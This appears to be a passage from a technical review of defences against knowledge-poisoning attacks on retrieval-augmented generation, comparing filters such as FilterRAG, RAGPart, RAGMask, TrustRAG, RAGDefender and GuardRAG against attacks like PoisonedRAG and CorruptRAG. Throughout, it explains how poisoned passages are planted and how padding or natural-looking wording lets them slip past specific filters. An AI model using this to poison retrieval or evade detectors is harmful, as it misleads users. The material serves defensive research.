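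RAGuard's extra checks also produce more false alarms. The re-implementation flags the most extreme 2.5% of clean passages on each of four criteria: a large gap in one direction, a large gap in the other, a high maximum score and a high similarity to the question. Up to 10% of clean passages are therefore expected to be flagged, and 9.8% were. At that rate, if the errors are independent, about 40% of ordinary questions would lose at least one of their five passages.

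Splitting the passage leaves the problem with averages in place, because each part's score is still an average. Kumar and Sahaym padded the medical poison with ordinary sentences from the clean collection. RAGuard's miss rate rose from zero to 52%, and the ordinary filter's rose from 6% to 36%. When they shuffled the words of the padding, both filters caught every poisoned passage. The false claim was the same in both versions, so the scores mostly reflected how fluent the padding was.

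### Counting words from the question and answer

FilterRAG looks for a different sign of poison. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reasoned that an attacker will fill a short passage with words from the target question, so that the retriever finds it, and from the target answer, so that the generator repeats it. They measure this concentration with a statistic they call Freq-Density:

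Freq-Density = (occurrences in the passage of words that match the question or answer) / (number of different words in the passage)

The defender doesn't know the attacker's target answer, so FilterRAG has a small language model answer the question from each passage alone and uses that answer in the formula. Words count as matching if their embeddings are similar enough, so synonyms can count. By default, FilterRAG removes any passage that scores 0.2 or more. For example, a passage with 30 different words and 12 matches would score 0.4 and be removed, while one with 70 different words and 7 matches would score 0.1 and be kept.

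A second version, ML-FilterRAG, trains a simple classifier on this statistic, the raw number of matches, the probability of the small model's answer, and perplexity. Perplexity may be useful alongside other features even when it is too weak to use alone.

Both versions worked well against black-box PoisonedRAG. With GPT-4 as the generator on Natural Questions, the ASR fell from 87% to 3%. The system gave the target answer to 2% of questions even with no poison in the collection, so almost none of the attack's effect remained. Accuracy was 82% with FilterRAG and 81% with ML-FilterRAG, compared with 83% for the unpoisoned system. Accuracy dropped more with GPT-3.5, from 83% for the unpoisoned system to 76% with FilterRAG. Edemacu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the filter removing clean passages by mistake.

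The results depend heavily on the threshold. On MS MARCO, another question-answering benchmark, with GPT-4, a threshold of 0.1 gave an ASR of 5% but an accuracy of only 62%. At 0.2 the figures were 9% and 84%, and at 0.3 they were 20% and 76%. The default of 0.2 is the best of these, but an operator with a new collection and an unknown attack would have no such results to choose from. ML-FilterRAG needs no hand-set threshold, but it does need labelled poisoned passages for training. Edemacu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra passages that imitated PoisonedRAG's, so the classifier was trained on the same style of attack it was tested on.

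The test also favoured the filters in other ways. Each question came with two poisoned and two clean candidate passages, and the system passed two of the four to the generator. A perfect filter could therefore always supply only clean text, which would be impossible if every candidate had been poisoned. Edemacu and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG, whose black-box passages begin with the target question, which almost guarantees a high Freq-Density score. They acknowledge that they don't know how well the filters would work against other kinds of poisoning.

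### Removing exact copies

An attacker who plants five passages for one question might plant the same passage five times. To check for this, Zou and colleagues computed a hash of every text in the collection and removed the duplicates. A hash is a short code that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different for any others. The ASR did not change for either version of PoisonedRAG on any of the three benchmarks, because GPT-4 had worded each false story differently and there were no copies to remove.

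Kumar and Sahaym tried a broader filter that also removes near-duplicates (passages with very similar embeddings). On Natural Questions, it missed 68% of PoisonedRAG's passages when they began with the target question and 99% when they didn't. Sharing the question made some passages similar enough to count as near-duplicates, which they rarely were without it.

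## Can the retriever keep poisoned passages out?

The retriever can often keep out passages that rank highly only because of text the attacker added for that purpose, but it cannot keep out false passages that are relevant to the question. The defences in this section mostly work on the match between the passage and the question, unlike a perplexity filter, which scores the passage alone. The most effective of these defences also make the retriever noticeably worse at finding genuine passages.

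### Rewording the question

A paraphrasing defence has a language model reword the question before the search, so that it no longer exactly matches the wording in PoisonedRAG's passages. Zou and colleagues still measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 79% to 93% after paraphrasing, depending on the benchmark and the version of the attack.

The likely reason is how retrievers learn. A useful retriever has to find the same passages however the user words the question, so training pushes the encoder to give sentences with the same meaning similar embeddings. The angle between embeddings shows how little a small shift can do:

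θ(q′, p) ≤ θ(q, p) + θ(q, q′)

Here q and q′ are the embeddings of the original and reworded questions, p is the embedding of a passage, and θ is the angle between two embeddings. In an invented example, suppose the two wordings have a cosine similarity of 0.98, an angle of about 11°. A poisoned passage scores 0.90 against the original question (26°), and the clean passage that would otherwise be retrieved scores 0.60 (53°). After the rewording, the poisoned passage is at most 37° from the question and the clean one at least 42°, so the poisoned passage still ranks higher. Rewording can reverse the ranking of two passages only if their angles to the original question differ by less than twice the angle between the wordings.

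Across the 13 attacks in RSB, paraphrasing had mixed effects. Zhang and colleagues found that it cut the ASR of AgentPoison from 99% to 48%, perhaps because rewording changes the trigger words that the attack depends on. But the ASR of one jamming attack rose from 87% to 97%, and that of Phantom, which tries to cause refusals whenever a trigger appears, rose from zero to 30%.

The attack may have caused little of Phantom's 30% ASR under paraphrasing. None of its passages reached the top five in the undefended test, and the team had chosen questions that the undefended system did not refuse. Paraphrasing changes both the search and the question that the generator sees, so it may cause refusals by itself. These refusals count as successes for the attack. When the team replaced the retriever with ANCE, Phantom's ASR rose to 35% even though the system still retrieved none of its passages. Running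 the paraphrasing defence on a collection with no poison would show how many refusals the defence causes.

Larger changes to the question's wording have more effect. In another RSB test, a language model spread each target question over a five-turn conversation, and the system used the earlier turns to rewrite the last one before searching. Black-box PoisonedRAG's share of the top five passages fell from 96% to 65%, and its ASR fell from 62% to 44%. However, a rewrite that differs enough from the original question to miss poisoned passages may miss genuine ones too.

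An operator can also paraphrase the passages instead of the question. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.3 70B in *RAGPart & RAGMask*. Paraphrasing worked against text from a gradient search, which it is likely to scramble, but not against fluent additions, whose meaning it preserves. It also requires running a large model over every passage in the collection.

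### Cosine similarity and limits on scores

Many retrievers compare embeddings by dot product, which depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them:

q · p = |q| |p| cos θ

If a retriever scores passages by dot product and the question's embedding has length 1, a passage whose embedding has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the question scores 0.9. A passage whose embedding has length 2 and a cosine of only 0.6 scores 1.2 and ranks higher. Cosine similarity ignores length, so an attacker gains nothing from a long embedding when the retriever uses it instead.

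Switching to cosine similarity defeats some attacks completely and barely affects others. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results on Natural Questions.

| Attack | ASR with dot product | ASR with cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom | 97% | 0% |
| BadRAG (also causes refusals after a trigger) | 81% | 35% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 63% | 61% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 63% | 63% |

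PoisonedRAG did worse in RSB than in the original paper, where Zou and colleagues used the dot product. Based on this comparison, RSB's switch to cosine similarity appears to account for only a point or two of the difference.

An operator who keeps the dot product can instead remove passages whose embeddings are unusually long. In RSB, this norm filter never lowered an attack's ASR on Natural Questions by more than one percentage point. But RSB used cosine similarity by default, and under that measure a poisoned passage doesn't need a long embedding to rank highly. Trying the filter with the dot product, where Phantom succeeds, would be a more informative test.

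The norm filter flagged almost no passages, so some of its detection figures make it look more effective than it was. On a version of HotpotQA with extra correct passages, it classified 82% of retrieved passages correctly against black-box PoisonedRAG, with a false-positive rate of zero. But only 18% of those passages were poisoned, so a filter that flagged nothing would also have been right 82% of the time. On MS MARCO, where 27% of the passages were poisoned, the filter's accuracy was 73%, which again matches that of a filter that flagged nothing.

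The reported miss rate on HotpotQA was 57%, which seems too low for a filter that flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues probably averaged the rate over all questions and counted those with no retrieved poison as 0%. If so, the filter missed essentially every poisoned passage that reached it.

A defence can also reject passages that are suspiciously similar to the question. A poisoned passage that begins with the question may match it better than any genuine passage does. Dahal and Xiong tested a score-based detector, which did well when only one of the five passages was poisoned. But a genuine FAQ page can also repeat the user's wording, and the attacker doesn't need an extreme score, because a passage only has to beat the fifth-best genuine one to be retrieved.

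### RAGPart: averaging over fragments

RAGPart limits how much one part of a passage can contribute to the passage's score. It cuts each passage into fragments, embeds each fragment separately, and averages the embeddings in groups. Five fragments can form ten different groups of three, so each passage gets ten averaged embeddings. The retriever runs ten searches, each using one averaged embedding per passage, and returns the passages that appear most often across the ten lists of results.

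The method relies on different parts of a genuine passage having similar embeddings. Some retrievers, such as Contriever, are explicitly trained for this by treating a random excerpt as equivalent to the whole document. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that other retrievers also have this property.

With the dot product, the score of an averaged embedding is the average of the fragments' scores. Suppose an attacker adds text to an irrelevant passage so that one fragment scores 0.9 while the others score 0.2. A group of three fragments scores (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.43, if it contains the poisoned fragment, and 0.2 if it doesn't. A genuine passage whose fragments all score 0.6 outranks the poisoned passage in every search.

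Embedding the fragments before combining them works better than joining their text first, which lets the added words influence the whole embedding. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this simpler version with Contriever on FiQA, the financial collection. It reduced a gradient-based attack's success rate from 95% to 76%, whereas RAGPart reduced it to about 1%.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also derive a condition under which majority voting should keep a poisoned passage out. Suppose a passage has N fragments, n of them poisoned, and the groups have size g. If a group is compromised only when it contains at least two poisoned fragments, the number of compromised groups must satisfy

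C(N, g) − C(N − n, g) − n·C(N − n, g − 1) < ½·C(N, g)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five fragments, groups of three and two poisoned fragments, the left side is 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, which is below the limit of 5. With three poisoned fragments it is 10 − 0 − 3 = 7, and the condition fails. The condition also rests on the assumption that averaging always neutralises a single poisoned fragment, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

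### RAGMask: hiding words and watching the score

RAGMask looks for short stretches of text that account for too much of a passage's similarity to the question. The retriever first fetches more passages than it needs. RAGMask then hides one stretch of each passage at a time and recomputes the similarity. If the similarity drops by more than a set limit, RAGMask leaves that stretch out. It then ranks the passages again using the remaining text.

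Hiding the poisoned sentence in an otherwise irrelevant passage should make the passage's score drop sharply. But hiding the most relevant sentence in a genuine passage may do the same, especially if the rest of the passage is about something else. A stricter limit therefore blocks more poisoned passages but also more genuine ones. The table shows this trade-off on FiQA with a ten-token mask, against AdvRAGgen, a fluent attack that Pathmanathan and colleagues designed to test their defences.

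| Largest score drop allowed | Finds a genuine passage | Retrieves a poisoned passage |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 57% |

Longer masks improved the trade-off. With a mask of 25 tokens and a limit of 0.05, the retriever retrieved a genuine passage 71% of the time and a poisoned one 9% of the time. Pathmanathan and colleagues could measure this because they knew the attack, but an operator would have to choose the settings without knowing it.

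In the last row of the table, poisoned retrievals fell from 95% to 57%, although a limit of 0.5 should allow nearly every drop and leave the passages unchanged. As expected if the passages were unchanged, the results were identical for every mask length, and the retriever found genuine passages exactly as often as it did with no defence. Something other than masking may therefore explain part of RAGMask's apparent effect in this experiment.

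### How well the two defences worked

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences with four retrievers. They took random passages unrelated to the target question and used each attack to modify them so that the retriever would return them. They counted an attack as successful if the retriever returned at least one poisoned passage, and they did not generate any answers. An ASR of 5% in this test is therefore not comparable with TrustRAG's 5% in RSB, which counts false answers.

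The table averages their results on Natural Questions over the four retrievers. RAGPart used five fragments in groups of three.

| What the retriever returns | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine passage, with no attack | 74% | 49% | 61% |
| Poison from a gradient search | 44% | Under 1% | 3% |
| Poison containing the target question | 71% | 1% | 6% |
| Poison written by AdvRAGgen | 80% | 5% | 7% |

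Both defences blocked most of the attacks, including AdvRAGgen, whose passages would pass an ordinary perplexity filter because they had about half the perplexity of the unpoisoned ones. However, RAGPart lost a third of the successful retrievals, although Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the loss of genuine passages as minimal. With the weakest retriever, ANCE, the share of questions for which a genuine passage was retrieved fell from 55% to 18%. Operators would risk losing genuine passages on every question, whether or not it was attacked.

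RAGMask's benefit and drawback may have been measured in different configurations. The table of genuine retrievals gives a mask length of one token, whereas the table of attacks gives ten. Unless this is a typing error, the 61% and the 7% do not describe the same system.

The gradient search had a low success rate even without defences, partly because it was limited to few steps. Against the Multilingual E5 retriever, it succeeded only 16% of the time after 30 steps but 90% after 100, so the shorter search tested the defences against only a weak version of the attack. Pathmanathan and colleagues repeated the test with 100 steps on a smaller sample, and both defences still kept poisoned retrievals at or below 6%.

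The gradient search used the retriever's parameters but did not account for the defences, so these were static tests. Pathmanathan and colleagues did not build an attack to defeat RAGPart's averaging, but they argue that one would require fragments with unusually long embeddings, which are hard to produce and easy to detect.

The defences also differ in the computing resources they need. Ten embeddings per passage would expand the Natural Questions index from about 2.7 million entries to nearly 27 million. RAGMask does not change the index but requires extra computation for every question. For example, hiding ten tokens at a time in ten passages of 200 tokens requires 200 runs of the encoder.

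### GMTP: checking whether the influential words look natural

RAGMask treats influential words as suspicious. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) proposes a further check on whether those words fit the surrounding text.

GMTP first uses the retriever's gradients to find the tokens that contribute most to a passage's similarity to the question. It then hides those tokens and checks how much probability a language model gives them based on the rest of the text. A low probability suggests that the passage is poisoned. In a genuine passage about OpenAI, the company's name may account for much of the similarity, but the rest of the passage makes the name easy to predict.

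Fluent padding can hide a garbled string from an ordinary perplexity filter, but GMTP can still detect the string if it contributes heavily to the passage's retrieval score.

GMTP is better suited to detecting text from a gradient search than text from black-box PoisonedRAG. In the black-box version, the influential words probably come from the target question, which is ordinary English. The false story that follows repeats many of these words, so a language model could often predict them when they are hidden. Testing GMTP only on gradient-based attacks would therefore reveal little about how well it performs against fluent ones.

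GMTP assumes that the attacker can run the retriever and generator but not retrain them. Such an attacker can check whether a passage ranks highly before planting it. An attacker who also knew about GMTP could choose influential words that read naturally.

### Relevant passages that are false

The attacks on RAGPart and RAGMask started from irrelevant passages, so retrieval depended entirely on the added text. This resembles one of the cases Pathmanathan and colleagues have in mind, in which a seller wants a product to appear in unrelated searches. It is less like PoisonedRAG, where the false story about Tim Cook is already relevant to the question of who runs OpenAI.

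Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their defences may fail when a false passage is relevant without any added text. A passage that puts Mount Everest in Spain is about as relevant to a question about the mountain's location as one that puts it between Nepal and Tibet. They argue that a defence has to deal with such passages during generation.

Zou and colleagues tested the false stories without the question at the front, which gives a rough idea of how well PoisonedRAG would work if a defence completely cancelled the question's effect. The stories alone had an ASR of 69% on Natural Questions, 100% on HotpotQA and 57% on MS MARCO, where they filled 36% of the top five passages. A defence might reduce these numbers further by disrupting the story's own match with the question, but it would probably disrupt genuine passages on the same subject too.

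### Giving more weight to trusted sources

Since the wording of a passage may not show whether it is true, a retriever can also take its source into account. RAGRank, a defence for systems that answer questions about cyber threats, adapts PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. PageRank gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it:

R(i) = (1 − d)/M + d · Σⱼ R(j)/L(j)

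Here M is the number of pages, the sum runs over the pages j that link to page i, L(j) is the number of links on page j, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A retriever can combine this authority score with similarity, so that a new page with no links to it ranks below an established one.

Unlike the other defences in the retriever, this one can favour a true passage over an equally relevant false one. But it also penalises genuine documents that are new or obscure. In cyber security, the first report of an attack may be what the user needs, and nobody will have cited it yet. A useful test would measure how often the system ranks such reports too low.

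An attacker may also be able to edit a trusted source. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's pages. Text planted this way would share the page's authority, so a test that places all the poisoned text on new, unlinked pages would overstate the defence's effectiveness.

### Retrieving more passages or adding more correct ones

An operator can try to dilute the poison by passing more text to the generator. If an attacker plants five passages and the system retrieves 50, at most 10% of the retrieved passages are poisoned. Zou and colleagues still measured an ASR of 41% in this setting. This is much lower than with five retrieved passages, but high given how little of the context was poisoned.

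Extra passages help only if they contain the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that most Natural Questions searches returned only one correct passage in the top five, and that retrieving more mainly added irrelevant text. Most attacks in RSB therefore remained effective at every retrieval depth tested.

Adding correct passages to the collection worked much better. For each target question, the team had GPT-4o-mini write five or 30 passages that supported the right answer. The system still retrieved five passages per question. The table gives the results on Natural Questions for black-box PoisonedRAG and for CorruptRAG-AK, an attack designed to make each planted passage as persuasive as possible.

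| Correct passages added per question | PoisonedRAG's share of the top five | PoisonedRAG's ASR | CorruptRAG-AK's share | CorruptRAG-AK's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 62% | 95% | 88% |
| 5 | 48% | 11% | 40% | 50% |
| 30 | 19% | 3% | 17% | 20% |

The added passages take slots from the poisoned ones and give the generator evidence against the false answer. With five correct passages added, PoisonedRAG's passages still filled nearly half the slots, but the attack succeeded on only 11% of the questions, so the contrary evidence probably mattered a great deal.

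CorruptRAG-AK filled fewer slots than PoisonedRAG but succeeded over four times as often. Its passages mention both the correct answer and the false one, which may help discredit the genuine passages beside them. It was also more resistant on other collections, with an ASR of 44% on MS MARCO even after the team added 30 correct passages per question. In the collection with five additions per question, retrieving more passages made this attack more effective because it brought in more poisoned ones.

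Competition for slots also makes the similarity measure more important. In the original collection, a related attack, CorruptRAG-AS, had an ASR of 93% under the dot product and 90% under cosine similarity. Adding five correct passages per question reduced these to 46% and 13%.

The test favoured the defender because Zhang and colleagues put the target question at the front of each correct passage, as black-box PoisonedRAG does with poisoned ones. Correct and poisoned passages were therefore on nearly equal terms. With five of each, poisoned passages filled 48% of the retrieved slots, compared with the 50% expected if the retriever had picked among them at random. With 30 correct passages, the share was 19%, compared with an expected 14%. Genuine articles rarely begin with the user's exact question, so ordinary additions to a collection might rank lower against poisoned passages.

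The team also added correct passages only for the 100 questions under attack, but a real operator doesn't know which questions those are. Natural Questions contains 91,535 questions, so writing 30 passages for each would add about 2.7 million passages, doubling the collection. The operator would also have to know the right answers in advance. An operator could more realistically add independent sources that cover the same facts, but RSB's figures do not show how much protection that would give.

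## Does comparing retrieved passages with one another expose the poison?

Comparing the retrieved passages often exposes the poison when an attacker has planted several similar passages for one question, but a single poisoned passage is much harder to find this way. Unlike a perplexity filter, a comparison can catch fluent poisoned text, and unlike most defences in the retriever, it can catch a false passage that is relevant to the question. However, honest passages can also resemble one another, and some filters that compare passages remove many honest ones.

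### Why poisoned passages resemble one another

PoisonedRAG's passages for a question all support the same false answer, and the same language model wrote them. Genuine passages usually come from different articles and cover different aspects of a subject, so their embeddings tend to be further apart. In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) measured this on MS MARCO and found an average cosine similarity of 0.976 between poisoned passages and 0.309 between genuine ones.

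Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, looked for the same pattern in three attacks on three benchmarks, with 900 cases in total. In 896 of them, the poisoned passages were closer on average to one another than to the genuine ones. But the contrast between poisoned and genuine passages was less dramatic. On Natural Questions, the average distance was 0.38 between black-box PoisonedRAG passages and 0.68 between genuine ones. For embeddings of length 1, distance and cosine similarity are related by

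d = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

so these distances correspond to similarities of about 0.93 and 0.77. How close genuine passages are to one another evidently depends on the encoder and the collection, which makes it hard to choose one threshold for every system.

### TrustRAG: two clusters, then the model's own check

Suppose the retriever returns five passages for the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" Three are poisoned, nearly identical, and name Tim Cook. The other two are genuine and name Sam Altman. Suppose also that the cosine similarity is 0.95 between any two poisoned passages, 0.60 between the two genuine ones, and 0.55 between a poisoned passage and a genuine one.

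*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) begins with k-means clustering, which assigns each embedding to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats. TrustRAG uses two centres, so here it separates the three poisoned passages from the two genuine ones.

The filter then checks how similar the passages in each cluster are, using their embeddings and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* gives fixed thresholds of 0.88 and 0.25, apparently for embedding similarity and ROUGE-L respectively. The poisoned cluster's similarity of 0.95 exceeds the first, and near-identical wording would easily exceed the second. The filter removes all three poisoned passages and leaves the generator with two correct ones.

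A second stage, much like AstuteRAG, deals with any remaining poison. The generator compares the passages with notes from its own memory, leaves out what looks irrelevant or malicious, and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable.

### RAGDefender: estimating the number of poisoned passages

RAGDefender, the defence that Kim and colleagues propose, first estimates how many passages are poisoned and then selects that many to remove. If a single passage can answer the question, it starts by dividing the passages into two clusters. It also finds the five highest-scoring terms in the retrieved set, using TF-IDF, a standard measure that favours words that are frequent in one passage but rare in the others. The estimate is then

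N = n_min if at most half the passages contain most of these terms
N = |R| − n_min otherwise

Here |R| is the number of passages and n_min is the size of the smaller cluster. The method assumes that poisoned passages share keywords, and therefore that the larger cluster is the poisoned one if those keywords are widespread.

In the example, the smaller cluster has two passages. All three poisoned passages probably contain most of the top terms, so N is 5 − 2 = 3. Three passages can form three pairs, so RAGDefender selects the three most similar pairs. It scores each passage by adding up the squared similarities of the selected pairs it belongs to. Each poisoned passage appears in two pairs and scores 2 × 0.95², or about 1.8, while the genuine passages score zero. RAGDefender therefore removes only the three poisoned passages.

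When a question needs facts from several passages, RAGDefender skips the clustering step and instead counts the passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both unusually high for the set.

The most striking result in Kim and colleagues' own tests of RAGDefender came from 100 Natural Questions target questions, each with 20 PoisonedRAG passages and five genuine ones. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the generator, RAGDefender cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 89% to 2%. They report that it detected 94% of the poisoned passages and estimated that, on average, 21.4 of the 25 passages were poisoned. If it removed that many, about 18.8 of them were poisoned and 2.6 were genuine, so it also discarded about half the genuine passages.

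Both steps were necessary. With 30 poisoned passages per question, the average ASR across six models was 34% with only the first step, 52% with only the second, and 5% with both.

### The same example with one poisoned passage

Now suppose only one passage names Tim Cook and the other four are genuine, with the same similarities as before. K-means puts the poisoned passage in a cluster of its own. That cluster has no pair of passages to compare, and the genuine cluster's similarity of 0.60 is below the threshold, so TrustRAG's first stage removes nothing.

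Zhou and colleagues intended the filter to keep all five passages in this case. If it always removed the tighter cluster, it would delete the four genuine passages and keep the poisoned one. Keeping all five lets the second stage compare their claims.

RAGDefender does worse in this example. The smaller cluster has one passage, so the estimate is either one or four. If it is one, RAGDefender finds the most similar pair, which is two genuine passages, and removes one of them. If the genuine passages share enough keywords to make the estimate four, RAGDefender removes all four and leaves only the poison.

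A real poisoned passage may be closer to the genuine ones than this example assumes. Kim and colleagues tested a single poisoned passage on HotpotQA with Vicuna-7B and measured a 20% ASR, the same as with equal numbers of poisoned and genuine passages. But HotpotQA questions use the other counting method, so the result does not show whether the clustering version fails this way.

Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG more thoroughly with one poisoned passage per question. The table shows their own results for PoisonedRAG, for which they used 100 questions per benchmark and Mistral-Nemo as the generator.

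| Benchmark | ASR with no defence | ASR with clustering only | ASR with both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68% | 54% | 13% |
| Natural Questions | 51% | 40% | 11% |
| MS MARCO | 43% | 44% | 12% |

As the example suggests, clustering alone helped little, and the second stage provided most of the protection. That stage relies partly on what the model learned in training, which is enough to answer many of the benchmark questions. Without any documents, Mistral-Nemo answered 70% of the Natural Questions targets correctly. With TrustRAG it answered 67% correctly under attack and 69% without an attack, so a defence that ignored the documents completely would have done equally well.

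The HotpotQA result is stronger evidence that the second stage makes good use of documents, because the model answered 57% of these questions correctly from memory and 74% with TrustRAG under attack.

### Looking for contradictions instead of resemblance

ReliabilityRAG, a 2025 defence for systems that answer from web searches, checks every pair of retrieved passages for contradictions, using a language model trained for that task. It then builds a graph with a point for each passage and a line between any two that contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of passages with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set.

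The method keeps the largest set of passages that are consistent with one another and removes the rest. If one of five retrieved passages is poisoned, the four genuine ones form the largest set, so the method removes the poison. If three are poisoned, they form the largest set, and the method removes the two genuine passages instead.

Even one poisoned passage can survive if most of the others don't address the question. Suppose one passage names Tim Cook, one names Sam Altman, and three discuss OpenAI's products. The three neutral passages are consistent with either answer, so two sets of four passages tie for largest, one for each answer, and the graph gives no reason to prefer the true one. This may be common, since Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of retrieved passages don't directly contain the answer.

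When evaluating their own defence, Jiao and colleagues also tested ReliabilityRAG against black-box PoisonedRAG. They used 100 questions from each benchmark and gave ReliabilityRAG ten candidate passages per question. Across three benchmarks and two generators, the ASR was between 12% and 20% with three poisoned passages and between 30% and 48% with five. On HotpotQA with GPT-4o, the ASR with five was 46%, compared with 30% for the undefended system. This is consistent with the example, in which ReliabilityRAG removes the genuine passages once the poisoned ones form the largest consistent set.

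RADAR, a defence from 2026, selects passages using a minimum cut, which divides a graph into two parts by cutting the links with the lowest total weight. If agreement between two passages strengthens their link, the cut will tend to keep passages that agree on the same side, whether or not they are true. RADAR therefore needs another basis for choosing between the sides. Its developers tested it on 500 questions per dataset, using false passages that repeated their text five times and others written by a DeepSeek model. According to *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, they did not report a false-positive rate.

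### GuardRAG: retrieving more before removing a cluster

If a filter removes three of five passages, the two left for the generator may not contain the answer. GuardRAG therefore retrieves ten passages instead of five. It first removes near-duplicates, keeping only the higher-ranked of any two passages whose cosine similarity is at least 0.98.

GuardRAG then groups the remaining passages by repeatedly merging the closest passages or clusters until the next merger would exceed a distance limit. To set the limit for each question, it finds the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and takes the midpoint of the largest gap between consecutive values. If that midpoint exceeds 0.702, it doesn't merge any passages.

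Jiao and colleagues describe one case in which the question was about an award won by a footballer's father. The five poisoned passages had nearest-neighbour distances between 0.32 and 0.36, while the other five passages had distances of at least 0.61. With the limit at 0.49, the poisoned passages formed one cluster and the rest stayed separate.

GuardRAG scores each cluster of at least three passages as follows:

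S = cos(q, μ) · log(|C| + 1) / (σ + ε)

Here q is the question's embedding, μ is the cluster's centre, |C| is its size, σ is the average distance of its members from the centre, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Large, tight clusters that are relevant to the question score highest. GuardRAG removes the highest-scoring cluster and passes everything else to the generator.

Jiao and colleagues report that, in their own tests, the attack success rate averaged over six generators was 4% on HotpotQA, 1% on Natural Questions and 8% on MS MARCO. They used 100 questions per benchmark, with five black-box PoisonedRAG passages for each question. GuardRAG also removed between 3% and 10% of the genuine passages.

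A separate test on HotpotQA used three poisoned passages and Llama-2-13B. Clustering and removal alone cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 76% to 8%, but only 60% of the answers were correct. When the system retrieved ten passages instead of five, the ASR fell to 3% and accuracy rose to 86%. Removing clusters therefore provided most of the protection, while retrieving more passages mainly improved accuracy.

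Jiao and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The first is that too few poisoned passages may not form a recognisable group. GuardRAG never removes a cluster of one or two passages, so a lone poisoned passage can survive however suspicious it looks. Removing near-duplicates can create this situation, because if an attacker plants five identical passages, GuardRAG reduces them to one.

The second limit is that genuine passages may resemble one another. In another case, the question was which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania. Five poisoned passages gave the wrong county and four genuine ones gave the right one, all in similar words. GuardRAG put all nine in one cluster and removed it, leaving only an advertisement for apartments. The generator still answered correctly, presumably from memory, but it no longer had any evidence.

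Jiao and colleagues also tested the second limit without any poison. On ordinary retrieved passages, the system answered 90% of questions correctly. When they added paraphrases of the correct passages, GuardRAG removed 36% of the retrieved text and accuracy fell to 72%. Adding near-identical copies rather than paraphrases did not reduce accuracy, because the system kept one version of each.

Similarity alone can't distinguish independent sources that agree from one attacker writing under several names. Independent news reports about the same event, or several manuals for one product, might look much like an attacker's paraphrases. An operator may also want the generator to receive passages that agree, since several independent sources are usually better evidence than one.

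### How much genuine text the filters remove

In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym measured how often three of these filters remove passages by mistake, using the same four collections as in their perplexity tests. The filters screened ten candidate passages per question, after an attack that planted five. The table gives false-positive rates for each collection, with the average miss rate in the last column.

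| Filter | Natural Questions | Medical | Financial | Legal | Average false-positive rate | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, first stage | 14.9% | 1.4% | 66.5% | 14.7% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| RAGDefender | 2.5% | 5.5% | 11.9% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 11.6% |
| Contradiction check from ReliabilityRAG | 45.8% | 18.5% | 53.2% | 50.7% | 42.0% | 92.2% |

TrustRAG's first stage caught almost all the poison in this version of the test, but it also removed two-thirds of the genuine financial passages. Its average of 24.4% is therefore not typical of any of the four collections. Financial documents often repeat the same tables and phrases, so their genuine passages may have formed tight clusters too. RAGDefender wrongly removed fewer genuine passages but missed a third of the poison in the legal collection.

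The contradiction check was worse than removing passages at random, since it discarded 42% of the genuine passages but only 8% of the poisoned ones. Five poisoned passages that agree can easily be the largest consistent set among ten, so this test was close to the method's worst case. Kumar and Sahaym also used their own version of the check with a small model, and that model may have found contradictions where there were none. Comparing all 45 pairs of the ten passages was also slow, taking about seven seconds per question on an ordinary processor, compared with a fiftieth of a second for RAGDefender.

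Kumar and Sahaym also ran the released code for TrustRAG and RAGDefender on PoisonedRAG's original passages for 100 target questions from Natural Questions. With ten candidates per question, TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the poison and 12% of the genuine passages, while RAGDefender removed 88% of the poison and 5% of the genuine passages.

When the filters received only the top five passages, 86 of the questions had five poisoned passages. TrustRAG removed every passage for 84 questions, so the generator would have had to answer those from memory. RAGDefender left an average of 1.37 poisoned passages per question. Its formula can't flag all five, because it always assigns at least one passage to the other cluster. Kim and colleagues assumed that the retriever would always return at least one genuine passage.

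These false-positive rates come from questions under attack, when each filter has a poisoned group to find. On ordinary questions, the most suspicious group consists of genuine passages. As published, RAGDefender's clustering version always flags at least one passage, so it flags at least 10% of ten candidates even when none is poisoned. Jiao and colleagues report a similar difference for GuardRAG on HotpotQA, where it removed 3% of the genuine passages during a PoisonedRAG attack but 11% when there was no poison. The 11% figure is the better guide to ordinary traffic.

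Losing a few passages doesn't always change the answer. Kim and colleagues found that RAGDefender reduced Gemini's accuracy on unattacked Natural Questions by only 2% and did not measurably affect the other models. Losing a passage would be more likely to change the answer in a collection with only one passage that answers each question.

### Attacks that plant only one passage

The best evidence on single-passage attacks comes from *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026), which tested TrustRAG against five of them, including its own. It used six generators and 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, keeping only questions that the system answered correctly without poison. The table averages the results over all generators and benchmarks, and includes RobustRAG for comparison.

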